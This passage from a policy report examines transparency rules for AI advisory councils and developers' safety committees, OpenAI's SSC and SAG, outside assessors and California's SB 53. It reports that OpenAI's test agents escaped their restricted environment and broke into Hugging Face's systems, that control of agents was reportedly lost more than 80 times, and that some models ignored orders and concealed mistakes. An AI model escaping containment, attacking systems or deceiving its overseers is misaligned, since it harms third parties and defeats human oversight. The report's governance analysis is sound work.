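4. The council or a group may hold a closed session to discuss protected information. A group may also hold one to discuss early ideas, until it has a draft. Either must publish its reason in advance and, within five working days, a summary of who attended, what they discussed and which options they dropped. It must record any session about protected information and keep the recording for two years.
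5. The council must publish a group's draft at least seven days before voting on it, or as soon as the group sends it to any official outside the council's staff, if that is earlier. With the draft, it must publish the papers the group relied on, any dissent, and the name of every person or company that supplied wording.
6. The council must debate the draft in public and, within 14 days, publish minutes that show what it changed and why.
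7. If the council has not published something that paragraphs 2 to 5 require, it may not vote until it has done so and seven more days have passed. In an emergency the chair may shorten the wait by giving written reasons, and the council must reconsider the advice at its next public meeting.
8. The council may leave protected information out of anything it publishes, but must say that it has done so. Anyone may complain to an independent reviewer, who must answer within 14 days and may order publication.

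A council whose advice is mostly classified would need a different rule, because it could not agree on much of its wording in public.

### The clause applied to three groups of five

Suppose a council has 15 members and a quorum of eight. On January 11, 2027, it sets up three groups of five to prepare recommendations on testing AI models, government purchasing and incident reporting. Under a plain quorum rule, all 15 members could work on the council's advice in private because each group is smaller than a quorum. The table compares that rule and a FACA-style reporting line with the model clause.

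| What happens | Quorum of eight | Reporting line | Model clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testing group's five members discuss early ideas | Private | Private | Private, with notice, a reason and a summary |
| The group agrees on its recommendation | Private | Private, if the council will debate it | Open |
| The council's chair asks the three group leaders to combine their drafts | Private | Private, if the council will debate the result | Open when they agree on wording |
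| A group sends its draft to a minister's adviser before the council sees it | Private | Open, because the group now advises the government directly | The council must publish the draft at once |
| Two members discuss the report over lunch, unasked | Private | Private | Private |

The council must publish the groups' members and interests by January 18. If the testing group holds a closed session on January 26 to discuss early ideas, it must announce the session by January 19 and publish a summary by February 2. An outsider might learn from the summary that the group considered compulsory testing and dropped it, but not which member argued against it. On March 2 the group meets in public and adopts its draft by three votes to two. The council must publish the draft, the two members' dissent and the list of contributors by March 16 to vote on March 23. Its minutes are due by April 6.

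The clause lets the public know three weeks before the council's vote that only three people supported the draft, and see a week before the vote who helped write it. Otherwise, the public would probably first see the recommendation at the vote, where the other ten members might simply trust the group.

If each group holds three closed sessions and one open meeting, the council's staff must publish 12 notices and nine summaries over about two months. This extra work is manageable with a one-page form. A body like South Korea's, whose groups met more than once a day on average while drafting the action plan, would find it much harder and might reasonably publish one combined notice each week.

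The council also needs time to debate what its groups produce. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's published agenda for a three-hour meeting on AI allowed ten minutes for the subcommittees' goals and half an hour for each of four subjects. Half an hour may be enough to debate a draft if members have had it for a week, but not if they are seeing it for the first time.

### Getting round the clause

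A council can most easily avoid the clause by having staff do the drafting. The chair asks the council's secretariat for a text, and the secretariat sends it to members one at a time for comments. Staff do not count under paragraph 1, so no group exists. The rule's drafter could remove that exemption, but then two officials could not discuss a paragraph without announcing a meeting. Paragraph 5 covers only groups' drafts, so it would not cover the staff's text unless the drafter extended it to every text the council votes on.

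Even without that change, outsiders could notice that a long report had appeared with no group named as its author. The staff's emails, which people in many places could request under freedom of information law, would show who asked for which changes. If eight members accepted the same compromise by replying separately to the secretariat, they also broke paragraph 3 by agreeing on advice outside a public meeting.

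Consultants' work is harder to trace because their files may sit on a private company's computers. The best place to start is the contract, which should show whether the consultant was hired to "support meetings" or to draft recommendations, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology planned for NAIAC's report. Payment dates can also help. If a consultant sent its final invoice before the group's first open meeting, the group may have had a finished text when it was supposed to be considering options. The council should publish these contracts and require consultants to hand over their drafts and correspondence, so the records survive after the contract ends.

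A council could also appoint one member as rapporteur to gather views and write the report herself. Because one person is not a group, she can telephone every other member and a dozen companies without giving notice. She may be the best person to write a short technical report. But a 60-page report with a single name on it, a unanimous vote and no record of rejected options should make readers suspicious. They can check the text for wording shared with companies' published submissions. A rule can address this problem by requiring a rapporteur to publish a list of everyone she consulted and the texts they sent her.

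Groups could also misuse the permission to discuss early ideas by holding ten closed sessions, avoiding calling anything a draft, and then adopting a polished text in the first five minutes of their only public meeting. The notices would show how many closed sessions they held, and the video would show how little they discussed in public. The summaries would be stronger evidence of misuse, because if they list no dropped options after ten sessions, either the members agreed on everything from the start or the summaries are incomplete.

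## What outsiders can see of developers' safety committees

AI developers do not publish minutes of their safety committees' meetings, so outsiders have to infer what the committees do from company policies, an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, and testimony in a lawsuit. The public record is fullest for OpenAI's committees, but outsiders still know much more about those committees' powers than about how they have used them.

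### Who decides at five companies

By mid-2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta had each published a policy for handling models that might be dangerous. The policies differ considerably in who makes the final decision, and not all provide for a committee.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a staff-level committee of company leaders from different departments. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety policy, the group recommends which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees that decision.

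Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They then shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who can choose most of the company's directors. Anthropic has since moved to version 3.0 of the policy. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard on AI companies, reviewers credited Anthropic with commitments to outside audits but urged it to restore the pause commitments it had weakened.

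Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, plans for dealing with a dangerous capability went to internal councils for approval. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, led the AGI Safety Council, which dealt with extreme risks. Microsoft's policy from the same month left the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, and Meta's left it to a leadership team.

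| Body | Who sits on it | Advises or decides | What the company publishes about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAG | Company leaders from several departments | Advises | Its role, and some of its conclusions in the reports that accompany new models |
| OpenAI's SSC | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | Decides, and can halt a release | Its chair, new appointments and an outline of its powers |
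| Anthropic (2025 policy) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide, and inform the board and the Trust | The policy, and the names of the officer and the trustees |
| Google DeepMind (2025 policy) | Company leaders, on more than one council | Approve plans for dangerous capabilities | The councils' names and some of their leaders |
| Microsoft (2025 policy) | Executive officers or their delegates | Decide | The procedure |
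| Meta (2025 policy) | A leadership team | Decides | The procedure |

Companies revise these policies often, so anyone relying on the last four rows should check the current versions. None of the five policies promised to publish minutes, votes or dissents, and only OpenAI's described a board committee with the power to stop a release.

### Advice that executives can reject

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). That would give the group the final decision, but it might change little in practice, because the members are company leaders who presumably still answer to the chief executive. The more immediate problem for outsiders is that they may never learn of an override, since the public would see only the released model if executives rejected a recommendation for stronger safeguards.

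OpenAI has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which may not require the SAG's involvement. OpenAI wrote it in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, and it applies mainly to models the company has released. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, compared the two policies. The older one makes the SAG responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient, but the coalition found no such assignment in the newer one. OpenAI could therefore apparently bypass the SAG without breaking the newer policy, which is the one California can enforce with penalties.

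OpenAI's most recent account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), leaves unclear how often either committee gets involved. It says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Determinations from these reviews "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. This could just be loose wording in a blog post, but read literally it allows a model to pass a review that neither committee sees.

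### What the SSC may do

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 and later described the committee's job as overseeing major model releases (OpenAI, 2025). The SSC's present powers come from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when the company turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for the commitments in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General, 2025).

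Under the memorandum, the SSC is a committee of the Foundation, not of the company. The Foundation and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also demand further safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. In these decisions, members may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and must ignore investors' potential gains or losses.

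The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever information the board gets about AI safety. That right to information is useful, but it does not cover problems that managers keep from the board.

The attorney general receives the contract and any important amendments to it. The Foundation must also give him advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority. It must therefore tell him before removing the SSC's power to halt releases, but the notice duty does not cover a decision to use that power or to approve a model over a member's objection. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter, but he has no scheduled meetings with the SSC. He could ask the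 people he does meet about the SSC, since OpenAI has promised him timely information about its operations.

The public can read the memorandum but not the two documents that define the committee's powers in detail, which are the contract and the resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on September 15, 2024. The memorandum quotes a single phrase from the resolution. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the resolution and the relevant parts of the contract, because outsiders cannot tell what "safety and security" covers. For example, the coalition wants to know whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which could reasonably be considered either a safety matter or a sale.

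The White House accord could complicate this arrangement. It calls for a board committee at each company to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). The SSC may not qualify, because it belongs to the Foundation's board. An obvious alternative would be the Audit & Risk Committee of independent directors that the company's own board has promised California. If that committee took the role, the audit reports would go first to a body that cannot halt a release, and the SSC's chair could attend its meetings only as an observer.

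### Two requests for delay

Most of what the public knows about the committee's conduct comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed a model, and the committee had met no pushback.

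Testimony at trial is better evidence than a press release, because a witness can face penalties for lying and the other side can question him. Kolter's testimony shows that the committee does more than approve what managers propose. But he was describing his own committee's work, and the quoted passages omit which models were delayed, when, why and for how long, as well as how many models the committee reviewed. Two formal requests would suggest a demanding committee if it had reviewed four models, but might not if it had reviewed forty. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

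Outsiders can infer little about the SSC's role from a delayed release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI held back an advanced model because its researchers had raised concerns, CityNews reported. OpenAI later named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back to meet its safety standards. The SSC has the final say on releases, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). It may have ordered this delay, approved it or only heard about it afterwards, and outsiders would see the same delay in each case.

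### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public still doesn't know what OpenAI had told its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) by then, or what the committee did.

Managers had several chances to alert the committee. Not For Private Gain's chronology, which draws largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, shows that on June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to one of the tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The break-in followed, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI revealed their role on July 21. The right remedy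 depends on whether the committee heard about the June warning. If it did and let the tests continue, it made a serious misjudgment. If nobody told it, it could not use its power, and the fault lies mainly in how information reaches it.

It is also uncertain whether the committee could have stopped the tests. The memorandum mentions halting the "release" of models, and these models had not been released. But it also gives the committee oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", and the approval right covers company actions in that area. The most natural reading is that these actions include restarting a dangerous test. The unpublished contract may confirm this reading, or it may limit the approval right to releases.

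OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the incident. A board committee is a sensible choice, since managers should not be the only people reviewing their own decisions. But one question for the investigation is whether the committee itself received warnings and how it responded. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by September 11, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety, according to Сизов.

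State officials have had trouble getting information too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were seeking answers about the break-in. California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and the company on November 16. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

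OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He pointed to a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, and said OpenAI would continue to share information with Bonta's office. No court has tested the allegations. If they are accurate, the attorney general did not get a clear view of the company's safety failures from the regular meetings in the memorandum. The lawsuit may produce records of what the SSC knew, just as Musk's lawsuit produced Kolter's testimony.

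OpenAI now publishes more about what its models do. In September it released six reports on unexpected behaviour and a procedure for publishing others, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. Employees can flag incidents, which the safety and alignment teams then investigate. The company described the six reports as an initial set, not a full account of known cases. The reports can help outsiders judge the models, but they need not reveal which executive or committee learned of the behaviour, or what they decided.

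### Paul Christiano's appointment

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Until 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing advanced models. He is keeping a government role, in which he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

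His appointment strengthens the committee because he specializes in the risks it has to judge and will be a non-voting observer on the company's board, not a director. Kolter had been the only Foundation director outside that board, so the committee now has two members who can observe it without belonging to it. The appointment also met a deadline in the memorandum, which gave the Foundation a year to have at least one director besides the SSC's chair who did not sit on the company's board. The campaign scorecard *OpenAI Report Card* counts two of the 11 directors as outside the company's board and criticizes the Foundation for doing the bare minimum, about six weeks before the deadline.

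The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to work on its grants. The memorandum obliges the company to provide, free of charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. *OpenAI Report Card* claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly, which is more specific than the text. If the SSC lacks staff, the Foundation's directors have the authority to fix it, but nine of the 11 also sit on the board of the company that would have to supply the staff.

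In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said the world should judge OpenAI and other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders cannot yet judge the committee he joined that way. They can verify that the committee exists and that a model was released late, but not whether the committee caused the delay.

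### The missing or unnoticed annual report

The memorandum requires the company to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. OpenAI completed the restructuring in late October 2025, so the first report should have appeared by late October 2026. It is unclear whether it has. There was no sign of it in news coverage by early December, but OpenAI could have published it without attracting attention, and the memorandum does not specify a title, format or place of publication. Anyone checking compliance would need to ask the company and the attorney general's office for a copy before concluding that OpenAI missed the deadline.

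Even a report that comes out on time might not mention the SSC, because the memorandum doesn't require it to. The report is also written by the company that the SSC is supposed to oversee. A report from the Foundation would make more sense if the purpose were to show how well that oversight works.

Not For Private Gain tried to fill this gap by proposing eight topics for the first report. Four of them concern the SSC directly:

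- what "safety and security" covers, with the wording of the contract
- when and how the committee has required safeguards or delayed a release, and its part in the decisions before the Hugging Face incident
- how much money, staff and access to OpenAI's technology it has, in figures that people can compare from year to year
- how and when OpenAI told it about safety incidents, and what it did in response

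The coalition also wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights will survive if the company goes public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Most of these requests would not expose trade secrets, since the dates of two delays, the number of staff and the date the committee learned of an incident reveal very little about how a model works. A detailed account of the reasons for a delay would be harder to disclose, because it might describe a weakness that OpenAI has not yet fixed.

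### Who controls what outside assessors publish

Outside assessors can see some of what a safety committee sees, so their reports could partly make up for what the committee doesn't publish. How much they reveal depends on who controls publication of the reports, and OpenAI has loosened its terms for publishing them over the past year.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. The contracts required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and OpenAI said that it reviewed their texts for confidentiality and accuracy. The contracts also treated results from unreleased models, and their own terms, as confidential. A tester could therefore be unable to explain why something was missing from its report.

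After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors "employee-like access". OpenAI then set out principles for assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is reasonable when a finding would help an attacker. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, OpenAI named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

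Transluce published the clearest terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's terms appear partly in its own announcement and partly in passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | OpenAI's contract extracts, 2025 | Transluce, 2026 | Apollo Research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's control before publication | Must approve the text in writing | Sees the report first and may request redactions of non-public information | May request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
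| What assessors may say about gaps | The contract's terms are confidential | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions |
| Main limit on content | Nothing from unreleased models without permission | No results on models used only inside OpenAI | Nothing based on talks with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

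The right to describe gaps is the biggest improvement. A reader who learns that OpenAI refused a request for certain test records knows what to ask about, even without seeing them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential to its agreement, under which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months.

Important limits remain. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish results about it. That restriction matters because the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on models that OpenAI had not released. Apollo's rule on conversations could keep the most revealing evidence out of its report. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, Apollo could report that only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found proof elsewhere. If OpenAI refused to confirm the statement, Apollo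 could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

The public knows less about the other two agreements. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, under "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers, whom the company calls the main audience for its work, and will publish some of what it learns.

#### The SSC as reader and referee

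Transluce's agreement gives the SSC a new role. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so at least one body outside OpenAI's management will know what the public version leaves out. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly, or take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee.

This makes the SSC a kind of appeals body on what the public may read. It could do this well, since its members must put the mission ahead of investors' interests. But the published terms include no commitment that the committee will explain its rulings, and they leave unclear whether it can overrule the executives on a redaction. Transluce could at least report that OpenAI's restrictions had affected its conclusions.

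#### Whether the access is enough

Critics think OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

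Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, arguing that a company under investigation should not approve the investigators or set different terms for each. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but Transluce's terms support part of its criticism. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI says it is checking for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Those are sensible grounds as long as OpenAI does not use them to keep out its critics.

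The scope of the assessments is a bigger obstacle to judging the SSC than the redactions are. All four organisations are studying models, tests or monitoring systems, and as thezvi points out, none is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Even if Apollo published everything it writes, readers might not learn whether executives rejected a safeguard the SAG had recommended, or whether the SSC ever heard about it. Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, may come closer, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results influence model release decisions.

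## Which laws reach a private safety committee

OpenAI can decline to renew its agreements with outside assessors, but a legal duty to disclose would be harder to escape. Open-meeting laws almost certainly impose no such duty on a developer's safety committee. Newer AI laws do require disclosure, but mostly of a company's procedures, which it can describe accurately without revealing what any committee decided.

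### Why open-meeting law stops at a private company

FACA covers a private group only if the federal government established it or "utilized" it to get advice. The Supreme Court interpreted "utilized" narrowly in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). For decades, the Justice Department had asked a committee of the American Bar Association, the lawyers' professional body, to assess candidates for federal judgeships. Two advocacy groups wanted the committee to follow FACA.

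Justice William Brennan accepted that the department had "utilized" the committee in the ordinary sense. But he thought Congress could not have meant the word so broadly, because a President who consulted his own party about cabinet appointments would then have to follow FACA. The Court confined "utilized" to groups much closer to the government, such as panels that the National Academy of Sciences forms for an agency. The bar association had set up its committee privately, without federal money or management. Three other justices agreed with the result, but they thought FACA's wording covered the committee and that applying it would unconstitutionally interfere with the President's power to choose judges. In 1994 the federal appeals court in Washington described the test as something like "actual management or control" of the group.

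OpenAI's SSC falls far short of this test. It oversees a company instead of advising a federal agency, and OpenAI agreed on the committee's powers with a state attorney general, not a federal official. The White House accord could produce a closer case if the administration asked each signatory's board committee for its compliance review and used the reviews to set policy. FACA still would not apply, because the government would be relying on the committees without running them, as it did with the bar association. That might change if officials began choosing the members or setting the agendas.

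Some states have their own tests for private bodies that do public work. Connecticut's comes from a 1980 case about Woodstock Academy, a private school that served as its town's high school. The state's supreme court held that the academy was the functional equivalent of a public agency and so was subject to the state's freedom of information law, which covers both meetings and records. Connecticut courts weigh four factors, none of them decisive: whether the body performs a governmental function, how much public money it receives, how far the government regulates or takes part in its work, and whether the government created it.

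The SSC would probably fail this test. No American government licenses AI models, so the committee is not doing the government's job, although deciding whether a model is safe enough to release resembles a drug regulator's work. The committee has no known public funding, and OpenAI created it in 2024, more than a year before it agreed with California on the committee's present powers. Government involvement is the strongest factor for treating the committee as a public body, since OpenAI made 20 commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, by Not For Private Gain's count. But neither attorney general chooses the committee's members or votes on its decisions. Banks are supervised much more closely, but their boards still meet in private.

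California law matters more to a company based in San Francisco. The Brown Act covers a private organisation if an elected local body created it to exercise powers that body could lawfully delegate. In 2001 a state appeals court applied that rule to a non-profit that managed a Hollywood business district for the City of Los Angeles. The equivalent rule for state bodies requires both state funding and a member who represents a state body, and the SSC has neither, as far as is publicly known.

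### California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) puts its main duties on large frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

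A large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles ten subjects. One is "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The Act does not mention committees here, so a general account of who is responsible could be enough. The framework must also describe how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but the company does not have to report how any particular review went.

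The company must then follow its framework, which gives it a reason to keep the framework vague. If the company promises that a named committee will review every model, it breaks the law by releasing one without that review, but the same release may be lawful if it promised only "appropriate review".

| What a large developer must disclose | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Its framework | The public | Reviewed yearly, with material changes and the reasons for them published within 30 days |
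| A summary of its assessments of a model's catastrophic risks, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The public | By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
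| Critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |
| Staff members' anonymous safety reports, and the company's responses | Its officers and directors | Every quarter |

Only the last duty brings information to the board. It lets directors hear warnings that managers might otherwise withhold, and if an employee accuses a director of wrongdoing, that director does not receive the report. At OpenAI these reports go to the company's directors, and the SSC's chair should also see them because he has a right to the board's information on AI safety.

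Information about a single committee decision is most likely to leave the company through a whistleblower. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes members of OpenAI's SAG. If executives rejected the group's advice about a release, and a member reasonably believed that the release created a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, she could tell the attorney general and the company could not lawfully punish her. The public might still not find out, because the state's public records law does not apply to her report and SB 53 does not protect employees who tell a journalist.

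Incident reports are also exempt from the public records law, and few incidents are reportable. Three of the four reportable kinds involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies. From January 1, 2027, the state must publish yearly reports on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

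SB 53 also prevents cities and counties from filling these gaps, because it overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

#### Changes in 2026

Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* covers the year's most notable AI laws and lists two on auditing, but no amendment to SB 53. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, who must meet independence and record-keeping requirements from 2029. SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent organisations that assess AI models. That system is voluntary and starts on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. An auditor could check whether a safety committee reviews what a framework says it reviews, but neither law appears to require developers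 to hire one.

Bigger changes may follow. In September, after the attacks by AI agents, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to verify companies' frameworks independently and to widen incident reporting. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that campaigners had criticised SB 53's high bar for reportable incidents. The recommendations, released in November, include cutting the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, licensing auditors, and considering whether state officials should assign auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

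The most important recommendation for committees would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. People who resign because executives overruled a safety committee have the most to disclose, but SB 53 does not clearly protect them if they speak out after leaving. None of the recommendations is law, and legislators cannot introduce new bills until December 7.

### What OpenAI published to comply

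OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. The company said the framework applies relevant parts of its older Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties (OpenAI, 2026).

The section on responsibility for managing risk takes up less than a page. It says that OpenAI maintains governance practices designed to meet the law's requirements and names the subsidiaries responsible for compliance in the United States and Europe. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on release decisions.

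The two safety committees have minor roles elsewhere in the framework. The SAG is one of several bodies and officials who may propose changes to it. OpenAI's lawyers run the process for making changes and present material ones to the SSC "for oversight". The framework does not give the SSC a vote on these changes or define "material", and DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 does not define it either. If OpenAI moved a safety duty from the SAG to one executive, it could treat the change as routine and leave it out of the published list of changes. It is also unclear whether rewriting the Preparedness Framework's appendix, which contains most of the detail, would count as changing the newer framework.

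The most revealing document about any one release is probably the written justification that OpenAI promises to keep for accepting a model's risks. The SAG's recommendations inform this justification "as available and appropriate". This only slightly weakens the coalition's complaint that OpenAI could bypass the group under the newer policy, because OpenAI can apparently decide that a recommendation was not appropriate. OpenAI does not promise in the framework to publish the justification.

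A reader can therefore learn that both committees exist and what a few of their tasks are, but not who their members are or what happens in their meetings, votes and disagreements. SB 53 probably doesn't require developers to disclose this information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the Act. A modest first step would be to require each framework to name the body that makes the final decision on a release.

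### The complaints that OpenAI broke the Act

A developer must follow its own framework, so outsiders can compare the framework with what the company publishes about each model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of violations on this basis at least twice.

The first dispute, in February 2026, concerned the Preparedness Framework and a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI argued that the framework required extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the model had gone through its "full testing and governance process". If the SAG considered the ambiguity before the release, its records would show which reading it chose. Without those records, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI adopted its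 interpretation before the release or after the complaint.

The September complaint was broader. The newer framework describes three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control, with harmful manipulation as a fourth category. The Midas Project found no tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which has no loss-of-control category. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

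The complaint is stronger on loss of control than on harmful manipulation. In its framework, OpenAI promises tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, so a missing tier for manipulation is weak evidence of a violation. But OpenAI also says in the framework that it currently estimates how likely and how severe loss-of-control risks are, and SB 53 requires a summary of such assessments, with their results, by the time a model is released. If OpenAI made the assessment, it should have published a summary, and if it did not, it seems to have broken its own framework. It might have a defence if the summary appeared in another document, or if it redacted the results and explained why. The reply that Forlini reports does not address this point.

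Each violation of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Attorney General Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He seeks $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law for each violation by each defendant. That law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which can include violations of other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could still become relevant.

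The suit also shows how much SB 53's public reports can leave out. Bonta says OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it admitted to investigators. He says the state is unsure of the full extent of the problem because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency," according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Even if his numbers are right, OpenAI may have complied with the incident-reporting rule, because it is not clear that any of the undisclosed incidents met the legal definition.

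### New York's RAISE Act and the European code

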